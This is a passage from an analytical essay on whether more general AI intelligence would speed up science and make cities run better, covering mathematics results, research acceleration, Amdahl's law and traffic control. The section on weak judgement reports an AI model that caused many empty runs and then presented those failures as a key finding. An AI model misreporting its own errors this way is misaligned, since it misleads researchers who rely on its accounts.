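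He finds some support in savants, people with one extraordinary ability alongside serious disabilities. Kim Peek, who inspired the film *Rain Man*, memorised every book read to him as a toddler, but as an adult could not explain many common proverbs. Such cases suggest that a person can have an excellent memory without strong abstract understanding. But they are rare, and many savants have brain abnormalities that could cause both the memory and the difficulties.

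Gwern rates his own proposal as unlikely to be right, but it is still useful because it separates memorising less from having fewer parameters, which the cognitive core idea combines. A model might need to memorise less to reason better, yet need more parameters to do it. In that case, developers who made models smaller would be removing what lets people generalise.

### Whether anyone has extracted a reasoning mechanism

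No one has yet extracted a mechanism for general intelligence from a larger system. The tiny networks were never part of a larger system, and each works on a narrow kind of problem. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, for example, has separately trained copies for grids, Sudokus and mazes.

Distillation comes closer, because the small model gets its abilities from a large one. But it learns to imitate the large model's answers and may arrive at them in a different way. Building Karpathy's core by distillation would show that broad reasoning fits into a small model. That would give engineers most of what they want, but it wouldn't show that the large model contained a separate reasoning part.

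A good test would be to give a small model and a large model the same textbook on a subject missing from both models' training. If the small model did as well as the large one in many subjects, its reasoning would not depend on the large model's extra knowledge. If it did worse even with plenty of time to read, either the missing knowledge or the missing parameters would matter. Researchers could tell these apart by repeating the test with a large model that had learned only what the small one knew.

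## Would more general intelligence speed up science?

The fifth premise is that a shortage of general intelligence is what holds back science and the management of cities. This could be true even if intelligence has no extractable core, because scientists would benefit from a more capable system however it worked. The best-known forecast of such benefits is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He predicts that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten.

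### Amodei's forecast

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed, controlling laboratory robots or telling people which experiments to do.

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field. One example is CRISPR, a gene-editing technique based on part of the bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about that part since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei also notes that the same few people often make several major discoveries, sometimes in projects with little money. He concludes that a shortage of talent limits such discoveries,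 and that with much more talent they would come at least ten times as often.

CRISPR may make this look easier than it is. Biologists in the 1990s could have pursued hundreds of other oddities in bacteria. Most would have led nowhere, and finding the useful one might have required experiments.

Amodei accepts that intelligence has limits. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data can also be scarce. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even a far more intelligent forecaster could see only slightly further ahead. Laws and habits also slow progress, and no amount of intelligence can change the laws of physics. For these reasons he is very sceptical that AI could produce 100 years of progress in biology in a single year.

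### Open problems in mathematics

AI has had its most dramatic effect on mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. During a wave of AI results in the six months to early December 2026, 32 of the top 100 were solved, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

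In October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems across most broad areas of mathematics. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all of them came from a single AI agent given a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that the computing for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples. A counterexample is a single exception that disproves a general claim, and a computer can sometimes find one by brute-force search.

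These results are good evidence that one general method can advance many parts of a science. It is less clear how much of the success comes from reasoning and how much from knowledge. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer writes that mathematicians usually have a few tricks that they apply repeatedly. One of his own, which he had recently used in a paper with Sabine Braun, appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. Recognising that the trick would work there took skill, but it also required knowledge of the trick. Knowing the favourite tricks of thousands of mathematicians is a big advantage over knowing only a handful.

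Mathematics also suits AI in ways that most sciences do not. A mathematician needs no laboratory, and a proof contains everything anyone needs to check it. Of OpenAI's results, 42% have a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. When checking is quick, failed attempts waste little time. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and got a full or partial result on roughly one in eleven. Drugs that enter clinical trials fail at a similar rate, about nine in ten, but each failure can take years to discover.

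Solving a problem also does not by itself produce a useful technology. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but had no doubt that people who understood the new ideas would find some.

### Research on AI itself

AI researchers have to run experiments as well as think, but their experiments run on computers and often give a numerical score. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up this work at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

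The size of the effect is uncertain. Different analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. "Twice as fast" also depends on the scale used, since no scale of AI ability has equal steps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Still, a gain of even 1.4 times would be large for a whole field of research. It would also be recent, since METR (2026) reported in February that AI tools from early 2025 had slowed experienced programmers down, while later ones speed them up.

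In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents independently completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

An agent with a 46% success rate can save researchers a lot of time, but only on work whose results are quick to check. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and explaining it to the agent and checking the result takes 15 minutes. If the researcher has to redo the 54% of tasks that fail, the average time per task is 0.25 + 0.54 × 3 = 1.87 hours, which is 1.6 times as fast as working without the agent. If explaining and checking take an hour and a half instead, the average rises to 3.12 hours,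 slightly longer than working without the agent.

### Weak judgement in open-ended research

Models do worse when nobody has defined the task precisely. Epoch AI tested them on work its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of the tested models' responses, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

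Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

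Sceptics can cite this as evidence that benchmark scores exaggerate what AI can do for science, but it also supports the fifth premise. If models can write code and run experiments but can't tell a discovery from a mistake, then the limiting factor is judgement, which most people would call part of general intelligence. A model with better judgement would speed up the research.

People still provide most of the direction at the leading companies. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI reports that its research organisation used 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work, but high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. People set the priorities, and they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

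In mathematics, too, it can be hard to tell whether the judgement came from a person or the AI. Epoch AI declined to count one problem as solved by AI because the people involved said they could not clearly separate their reasoning from the AI's. One of them thought humans had clearly made some of the most important decisions.

### AlphaFold and protein structures

AI's most famous contribution to laboratory science came from a specialized model, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, which largely determine what they do. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the amino acid sequence, usually in minutes or hours. Its creators won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

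AlphaFold's designers built it for one problem, predicting protein structures, and it can't plan an experiment or read a paper. They had unusually good training data, because biologists had spent fifty years collecting well over 100,000 protein structures in a public database. They could also measure its success fairly, in a regular contest where programs predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Amodei calls AlphaFold a narrow tool in a narrow domain, but thinks it proves that AI can solve important biological problems far better than people can. It does prove that, but it is better evidence for the value of data and a clear measure of success than for the value of general intelligence.

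AlphaFold also did not speed up all of biology equally. If developing a drug takes twelve years, including one spent finding the shape of a protein, then getting the shape instantly still leaves eleven years of work.

### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point about computers in 1967. If a share p of a job's time goes on work that becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

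speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 20 months, half of it thinking and half of it waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the thinking takes one month instead of ten. The experiments still take ten months, so the project takes 11 months instead of 20, which is about 1.8 times as fast. If the thinking took no time, the project would still take ten months.

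| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking ten times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Pure mathematics is near the bottom of the table, which helps explain why AI could change it so quickly. Amodei's forecast implies that biology as a whole becomes about ten times faster. Speeding up only the thinking could achieve that only if thinking took at least 90% of the time, and very few biologists would say it does. So the forecast depends on AI changing the experiments as well.

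The same limit applies to programming. Thomas Kwa of METR used a similar argument in a post estimating how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers. If programmers spend half their time on other work that they can't skip, faster coding can at most double their output of code. Even a doubling may overstate the benefit. In the discussion of Kwa's post, one person says that AI lets their company test more product ideas more cheaply, but that the company finds good ones about as often as before.

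OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and limited computing power may hold them back more as other obstacles disappear. But according to Lorica, METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

### Mukunda's argument from feedback

In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, the columnist Gautam Mukunda (2026) argues that intelligence is only as powerful as the feedback it gets, and he thinks AI companies assume that intelligence is all anyone needs. AI has changed mathematics, programming and weather forecasting because these fields have plenty of data, fast feedback and clear right and wrong answers. Without feedback, small errors build up. If each of the 100 steps in a plan has a 99% chance of being right, there is only a 37% chance that all of them are. A programmer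 can test and fix each step before taking the next, but a cancer researcher may wait years to see how patients respond. Mukunda says that intelligence might raise the researcher's "hit rate" but cannot remove the wait.

He adds that people use intelligence first where feedback is fastest, so the remaining problems are those where more intelligence helps less. He therefore doubts that the power of intelligence will keep growing. The Riemann hypothesis was settled two months after he wrote this, which is consistent with his view, since he would expect AI to do well in mathematics.

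One of his examples is the atomic bomb. The Los Alamos laboratory, which employed many of the world's best physicists, accounted for only 4% of the cost of the Manhattan Project. About 80% went on the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Costs are a poor guide to what holds a project back, because a cheap part can still delay the rest. In this case, though, the plants did limit the pace, because the physicists could not have finished a bomb without enough uranium or plutonium, however quickly they worked. But scientists also had to work out how to make plutonium before anyone could build a plant for it.

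His other example, the invention of the aeroplane, gives more support to Amodei. In 1903 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aircraft crashed into the Potomac River. The Wrights had tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, and Mukunda credits their success partly to this constant correction. But the Wrights had built the wind tunnel themselves. They were clever enough to devise a faster and less dangerous way to get feedback than crashing full-sized aircraft.

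### Ideas that get harder to find

Mukunda also cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, who found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. The number required therefore doubled about once a decade, and chips kept improving at a steady rate only because companies kept hiring more researchers.

This matters for AI because faster progress would also use up the easy ideas faster. Suppose biology followed the same pattern, so that every ten years' worth of progress doubled the effort needed for the next step. A tenfold increase in research effort, held steady for ten years, would produce only about 30 years' worth of progress. Fitting 50 years' worth into ten would take about 45 times the original effort, and 100 years' worth would take almost 1,500 times. Amodei's millions of fast-running copies might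 supply that much thinking, but they would not by themselves provide 1,500 times as many laboratories.

Biology may not follow the pattern of computer chips, whose parts approached physical limits on how small they could be. Ideas may also get harder to find partly because each generation of scientists has more to learn before it can contribute. AI models that have already read most of the literature would not have that problem, and they might find connections between fields that no single person knows well, as OpenAI's model did with Sauer's trick. Even for AI research, forecasters expect returns to decline somewhat. Mukunda reports that Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought give roughly 60% odds that fully automated AI research would compress three years of progress into one, and that they assume returns fall as software approaches its limits.

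### Redesigning the experiments

Amodei mainly objects that arguments like Mukunda's treat AI as only a tool for analysing data. He imagines it as a virtual biologist who also designs experiments, runs them with robots and invents new methods of measurement. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps, but a good scientist can shorten the list.

Suppose the 20-month project consists of ten rounds, each with a month of thinking and a month of experiments. If thinking becomes ten times faster, each round takes 1.1 months and the project takes 11. If the AI also chooses experiments well enough to need only four rounds, the project takes 4.4 months, 4.5 times as fast as the original. If robots then halve the time each experiment takes, the project takes 2.4 months, 8.3 times as fast as the original. In this example, a better hit rate saves more time than instantaneous thinking would, though Mukunda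 mentions it as though it were a minor benefit.

These figures are invented, and the important ones are the hardest to predict. A robot can work through the night and make fewer pipetting mistakes, but the bacteria still divide at the same rate. Running many experiments at once helps only if they don't depend on one another's results. Choosing better experiments requires the kind of judgement that Epoch AI found lacking in current models.

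Amodei thinks clinical trials could get much faster too, because they are slow mainly when a drug barely works. The average new cancer drug extends life by a few months, and distinguishing such a small benefit from chance takes a huge study. Halving the size of an effect usually quadruples the number of patients a trial needs. A drug that cured nearly everyone would need a much smaller trial. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against Covid in about nine months. This part of his argument is plausible, but it assumes that AI will find drugs that work extremely well, and trials are needed to test whether they do.

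The fifth premise is therefore close to true of mathematics, where almost all of the work is thinking. It is partly true of AI research, although judgement and computing power already limit the gains there. In biology, a shortage of intelligence is probably one of several obstacles, and Amodei's tenfold acceleration remains a forecast. A drug against ageing would be among the hardest cases, because biologists would have to wait to see whether people who took it lived ten years longer, unless they found an early sign, perhaps in the blood, that reliably predicts lifespan.

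## Would more general intelligence make cities run better?

In 2016 Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, helped start City Brain, a project to run the Chinese city of Hangzhou more efficiently with data and AI. In *Future Cities Advisory Outlook 2025*, a report for the UN's agency for cities, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) predict that AI will eventually let a city run on a tenth of the resources it uses today. Such large savings might be possible if the fifth premise is true and a shortage of intelligence is what holds cities back.

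Running a city involves three kinds of task. Control tasks have a clear measure of success and quick feedback. For example, traffic signals should keep waits short, a power grid has to match supply to demand from second to second, and a water company has to keep up the pressure without bursting its pipes. Planning tasks, such as choosing a tram route or finding land for 20,000 homes, depend on guesses about where people will live and work in thirty years. The third kind requires choosing between groups with conflicting interests. A bus lane may save passengers ten minutes a day but remove parking spaces that shopkeepers' customers use.

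### Traffic signals

Most of the measured results come from traffic signals. Google's Green Light, a specialised system, uses data from Google Maps to recommend new signal timings, which city engineers can apply in as little as five minutes. Google (2025) reported in May that Green Light was running in 18 cities and at 114 junctions in Boston. The company said it could reduce stops by up to 30% and emissions at junctions by up to 10%.

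These figures are maximums, not averages, and they come from Google. According to Google's *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI*, the estimate for stops compares traffic before and after the new timings, while the estimate for emissions comes from a model. Before-and-after comparisons can mislead. If road works double the queues at a junction for a month, engineers are more likely to change its timings, but the queues will shrink when the works end even if the timings stay the same. A fairer test would also measure similar junctions that kept their old timings. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* adds that engineers have to consider pedestrian safety and truck routes, which a count of stops leaves out.

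Hangzhou's City Brain, which analyses video from junctions and the locations of cars and buses, has the most striking figures. CNN (2019) reported that the system coordinated more than 1,000 signals and that Hangzhou had dropped from fifth to 57th among China's most congested cities. Alibaba credited City Brain and said that ambulances and fire engines now arrived in half the time. Alibaba Cloud's *City Brain* also claims a 15% rise in average speed on some roads in one district.

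A city's rank is a poor measure, because it can improve when other cities get worse. Shine's *Brainpower to tackle city traffic headache* attributes the fifth place to a 2015 TomTom report, but CNN does not say who compiled the later list, so the two may not be comparable. Hangzhou also restricts driving by number plate, as Feng, Peng and Guo describe in *The Rationality Assessment and Optimization of the Graded Traffic Restricted Zone*, and it has built a metro network. City Brain probably helped, and Guo and Leong's *Optimizing Urban Mobility in Hangzhou* reports better traffic flow where the city first tried it. But City Brain did not end congestion. The Zhejiang Provincial Department of Transport's *杭州交通治理在线平台项目通过验收* describes a newer platform that identified 299 congested spots in the city.

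Shanghai has a larger and more recent system. Xinhua's *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026) reports that AI built for traffic control raised average speeds by 4.1% at more than 1,200 junctions, by 14.3% on 15 main stretches of road and by 12% in five districts. The gains may be larger on the main roads and in the districts because the AI coordinates several junctions there, or because the police chose roads with more room for improvement. The report does not identify who measured the speeds.

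In Beijing, 13 junctions switched to signals controlled by a large AI model. According to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026), speeds rose by about 21%. The article contrasts the new signals with traditional ones, which keep the same timings all day. Actuated signals, a much simpler technology, can also beat fixed timings by keeping a light green while detectors register approaching cars. iMOVE's *AI Optimisation for Corridor Performance* (2026), an Australian study that simulated 36 traffic scenarios, found actuated signals clearly better than fixed timings, especially at peak hours. *Chat2SPaT* (2025) notes that most traffic agencies still use fixed timings because they are cheap and reliable. Some of the improvement credited to AI may therefore come from simply having sensors.

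A simple rule called Max-Pressure can also beat AI. For each direction, it takes the number of cars waiting to go and subtracts the number already on the road ahead, then gives the green light to the direction with the highest result. If 12 cars are waiting to go north and 9 are on the road ahead, the result is 3. If 8 are waiting to go east and 1 is on the road ahead, the result is 7, so the eastbound cars go first. *CROSS* (2026) compared this rule with several specialised AI controllers on real traffic data that the controllers had not trained on, and the rule did best.

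### Language models as controllers and planners

A general model seems most useful at a junction when something unusual happens. *ReasonLight* (2026) supplements a specialised signal controller with a general model that examines camera images and can overrule the controller, for example when an ambulance is approaching. In tests with events absent from the controller's training, this cut emergency vehicles' waiting time by up to 88.7%, while ordinary traffic moved about as well as before. *Virtual Traffic Police* (2026) recommends that language models supervise conventional controllers rather than replace them, because a language model may respond too slowly and an unreliable decision could cause a crash.

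Planning is harder for general models than forecasting. *USTBench* (Lai, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on questions from nine simulated urban tasks. One of the best, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered 79% of forecasting questions correctly, such as how congested a road would be five minutes later. It scored only 45% on planning questions, such as where to put a new hospital, and 50% when it had to review an earlier answer using feedback. Guessing would give 25%. Models trained to reason about mathematics and logic did not consistently beat ordinary ones. These models are all old now, and current ones would presumably do better.

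In *CityPlanner*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used newer models and real maps of Chinese cities. The tasks were to assign uses to plots of land, choose new roads and place charging stations for electric cars. A program checked and scored each plan. The researchers compared conventional search methods, which repeatedly alter a plan and keep the improvements, with three general language models and with CityPlanner, an eight-billion-parameter model they had trained for these tasks. The best scores on the largest problems were as follows.

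| Task | Search method | General model | CityPlanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use | 0.451 | 0.370 | 0.451 |
| New roads | 0.690 | 0.527 | 0.704 |
| Charging stations | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.397 |

The best search method beat the best general model in eight of nine comparisons, across three tasks and three problem sizes. Before specialised training, the model behind CityPlanner produced a valid plan less than a quarter of the time, and afterwards it always did. But CityPlanner's lead over the search methods on the largest problems is small enough that it could be due to chance. The general models were Qwen3.5, MiMo V2.5 and DeepSeek-V4, so the leading closed models might have done better.

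The scoring program also fixed the answers to the most controversial questions in advance. In the land-use task, the instructions specified how many plots of each type the area needed. The score weighted meeting those numbers at 0.6, serving demand at 0.3 and cost at −0.2. In a real city, people argue about how many plots should be homes or parks and how much to spend on them.

According to *Towards Spatio-Temporal Intelligence Systems in Urban Space* (2026), a survey from October, most research on AI control of cities still deals with one urban system at a time, in simulations or on recorded data. The survey describes a substantial gap between this work and safe control of several systems in a real city.

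### Two earlier attempts to plan cities by computer

In 1969 New York's mayor, John Lindsay, and the RAND Corporation set up an institute to apply mathematical modelling to the city's problems. Its best-known work was for the fire department. Because the analysts could not predict how many lives or buildings a fire company would save, they concentrated on how quickly it could reach a fire. They found that the average distance from a fire to the nearest available company is roughly proportional to √(area / number of available companies).

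Suppose two districts of equal size have nine companies each. In the quiet district, one company is usually out at a fire, so closing a company reduces the number available from eight to seven and raises the average distance by 7%, a factor of √(8/7). In the busy district, five companies are usually out, so a closure reduces the number available from four to three and raises the distance by 15%. A planner who assumed that every company was always available would expect a 6% increase in both districts.

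The journalist Joe Flood argues in *The Fires* (2010) that the institute's studies made this kind of mistake, and that politicians protected fire stations in influential neighbourhoods. The city closed fire companies in poor areas where fires were common, such as the South Bronx, much of which burned down during the 1970s. The closures' share of the blame is disputed, because landlords were also abandoning their buildings and the city was running out of money.

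Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, attempted something more ambitious in his book *Urban Dynamics* (1969), which simulated 250 years of an imaginary city. He concluded that building cheap housing for the poor makes a city worse off, because it uses land that employers need and attracts more people looking for work. He recommended demolishing slums and encouraging business instead. But the model contained very little data from real cities, and it did not track what happened outside the city. If demolition drove poor families into the next town, the simulated city improved and the families' problems were no longer counted.

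In *Requiem for Large-Scale Models* (1973), the planner Douglass Lee listed seven faults of large urban models. Among other things, they were meant to explain too much at once, needed too much data, cost too much and were too complicated for anyone to understand. He advised planners to start from a particular policy problem and build the simplest model that would help. Cheap computers and mobile phones have since made processing and data much less of a problem. But more powerful AI could make the complexity worse, because a simulation of a million residents who talk to each other is much harder to check than Forrester's equations.

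### A new road that slows everyone down

A traffic controller needs to account for how drivers will respond, even if it makes better predictions about roads. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that adding a road can make everyone's journey take longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End each morning and can go through either A or B.

- Start to A and B to End are narrow roads that take T/100 minutes, where T is the number of drivers using them.
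- Start to B and A to End are wide roads that always take 45 minutes.

The drivers split evenly, 2,000 through A and 2,000 through B. Each spends 2,000/100 = 20 minutes on a narrow road and 45 on a wide one, for a total of 65 minutes.

The city now opens a free link from A to B that takes no time to drive. The first driver to use it can take both narrow roads and arrive in 20 + 20 = 40 minutes, so others copy them. Eventually all 4,000 do, and each narrow road takes 40 minutes. Everyone's trip now takes 80 minutes instead of 65. No driver can do better by switching back, because one narrow road and one wide road would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

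A controller that evaluated the link using the old traffic would predict a saving of 25 minutes. To predict correctly, it has to model the drivers' choices as well as the roads. *Addressing the urban congestion challenge based on traffic bottlenecks* (Blumenfeld Lieberthal, Serok and colleagues) notes that navigation apps have made travel time the key factor in choosing a route, so real drivers increasingly behave like those in the example. Self-driving cars may respond to incentives too. *Study: Self-driving cars could increase urban congestion* (Plautz, 2019) describes an analysis in which they circled the streets to avoid paying for parking.

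A controller that could tell each driver where to go would do slightly better than closing the link. The average is lowest, at 64.7 minutes, when 500 drivers use the link and take 45 minutes while the other 3,500 take 67.5. But compared with closing the link, 3,500 people lose two and a half minutes each so that 500 can save 20. Even a controller that understood the traffic perfectly would need someone to decide whether that is fair and who the 500 should be. The city could have drivers take turns, but the drivers would have to accept the arrangement.

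### Hayek's argument from dispersed knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner can run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and changes constantly. For example, a baker knows that the morning delivery could come at five instead of eight, and a plumber knows that one customer's leak can't wait, but neither fact is in any database. Hayek thought that prices solve this problem. If driving into the centre at rush hour costs £5, the baker will change the delivery time and the plumber will pay, without the city having to know either fact.

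Planners now have far better information than in Hayek's day. Phone data shows where traffic is slow within minutes, and a more intelligent system could infer much more from the same data. A stronger general model should also be better at working out which data it needs. Most tests of urban AI supply the relevant data, but *UrbanDS* (2026) gives agents a question and has them find the useful datasets in a large collection.

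Sensors record what people do, not what they would do if conditions changed or how much they would mind. Simulated residents might help predict what people would do. *SimCity* (2025) uses language models to play the households, companies, central bank and government of an imaginary city. *GenWorld* (2026) uses census data to place its residents in particular buildings, schools and workplaces, because many earlier simulations ignored real distances. According to *CityReal* (2026), earlier simulated residents could not develop habits from their own experience. That is a serious weakness if a planner wants to know whether people will still be cycling to work two years after a cycle lane opens.

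A city could also use AI to ask a million people what they need. But if traffic lights favoured drivers who said their journey was urgent, drivers would soon say that every journey was. Charging for priority would discourage exaggeration, but it would also give richer people more influence. A planner can combine prices with experiments. Stockholm tried a congestion charge for about seven months in 2006, and traffic into the centre fell by roughly a fifth. Most residents had opposed the charge beforehand, but a majority of the city's voters then chose to keep it. Many had apparently not known how they would feel about it until they lived with it, so even a perfect survey before the trial would have given the wrong answer.

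### Rittel and Webber's argument from disputed goals

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught planning at Berkeley, called most planning problems "wicked", meaning that people disagree about what the problem is as well as how to solve it. One resident blames high rents on a shortage of new buildings, another on investors and a third on low wages, and each diagnosis implies a different remedy. No test can show that a plan is correct, because people judge it by different values. Planners also can't experiment freely, since a motorway through a neighbourhood is very hard to undo.

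Better simulation would reduce the last problem, and a more intelligent planner might reduce the others by finding options that nobody had considered. Suppose a developer wants ten storeys and the neighbours want nothing built because they would lose their afternoon sun. A building with its tall end on the other side of the plot might satisfy both. AI can also help people find common ground. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind tested a language model trained to write statements that a divided group could support. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

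This reply works when the conflict comes from misunderstanding or lack of imagination, but not when the interests really are opposed. If the neighbours simply want no new residents, any decision will leave one side worse off by its own standards. An AI system could calculate the consequences of each choice, but somebody still has to choose, and the losing side has to accept that person's right to do so.

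### When data, authority or agreement is missing

A stronger general mechanism would add most where data are missing, because it could notice the gap and suggest how to fill it. Something similar has already happened in Shanghai, where the traffic system traced jams outside a hospital to its full car park, according to Shanghai Observer's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026). A lane that changes direction with demand then raised average speeds there from 17.5 to 26.4 kilometres an hour, but the car park was still full. Beijing Daily's *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026) reports that a hospital in Beijing added 800 parking spaces. Adding spaces takes land and money as well as a good diagnosis.

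An AI system that recommends the best plan for a whole city can't make the city's departments carry it out. In *Urban management in authoritarian China*, Lin and Wang describe how departments pursue their own interests at the expense of the rest of the city. They also argue that better information is unlikely to change officials' behaviour much, because promotion depends heavily on keeping order. Their account of City Brain is based largely on official documents and on interviews with ten local officials and three scholars. A government could give an AI system authority over departments, but residents would then disagree about what the system should aim for.

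The fifth premise is therefore partly true of control and planning. More intelligence would help with unusual events and with predicting how people will respond. But simple rules already handle much of the routine work, and planners may wait decades to learn whether they were right. Groups in a dispute usually lack agreement, not intelligence. For example, Wang's own report shows that in two typical Chinese cities, only about 10% of cars are on the road at peak hours, so in principle a city could manage with roughly a tenth of its cars if people shared them. Software can already match passengers with cars, but most owners would rather keep their own.
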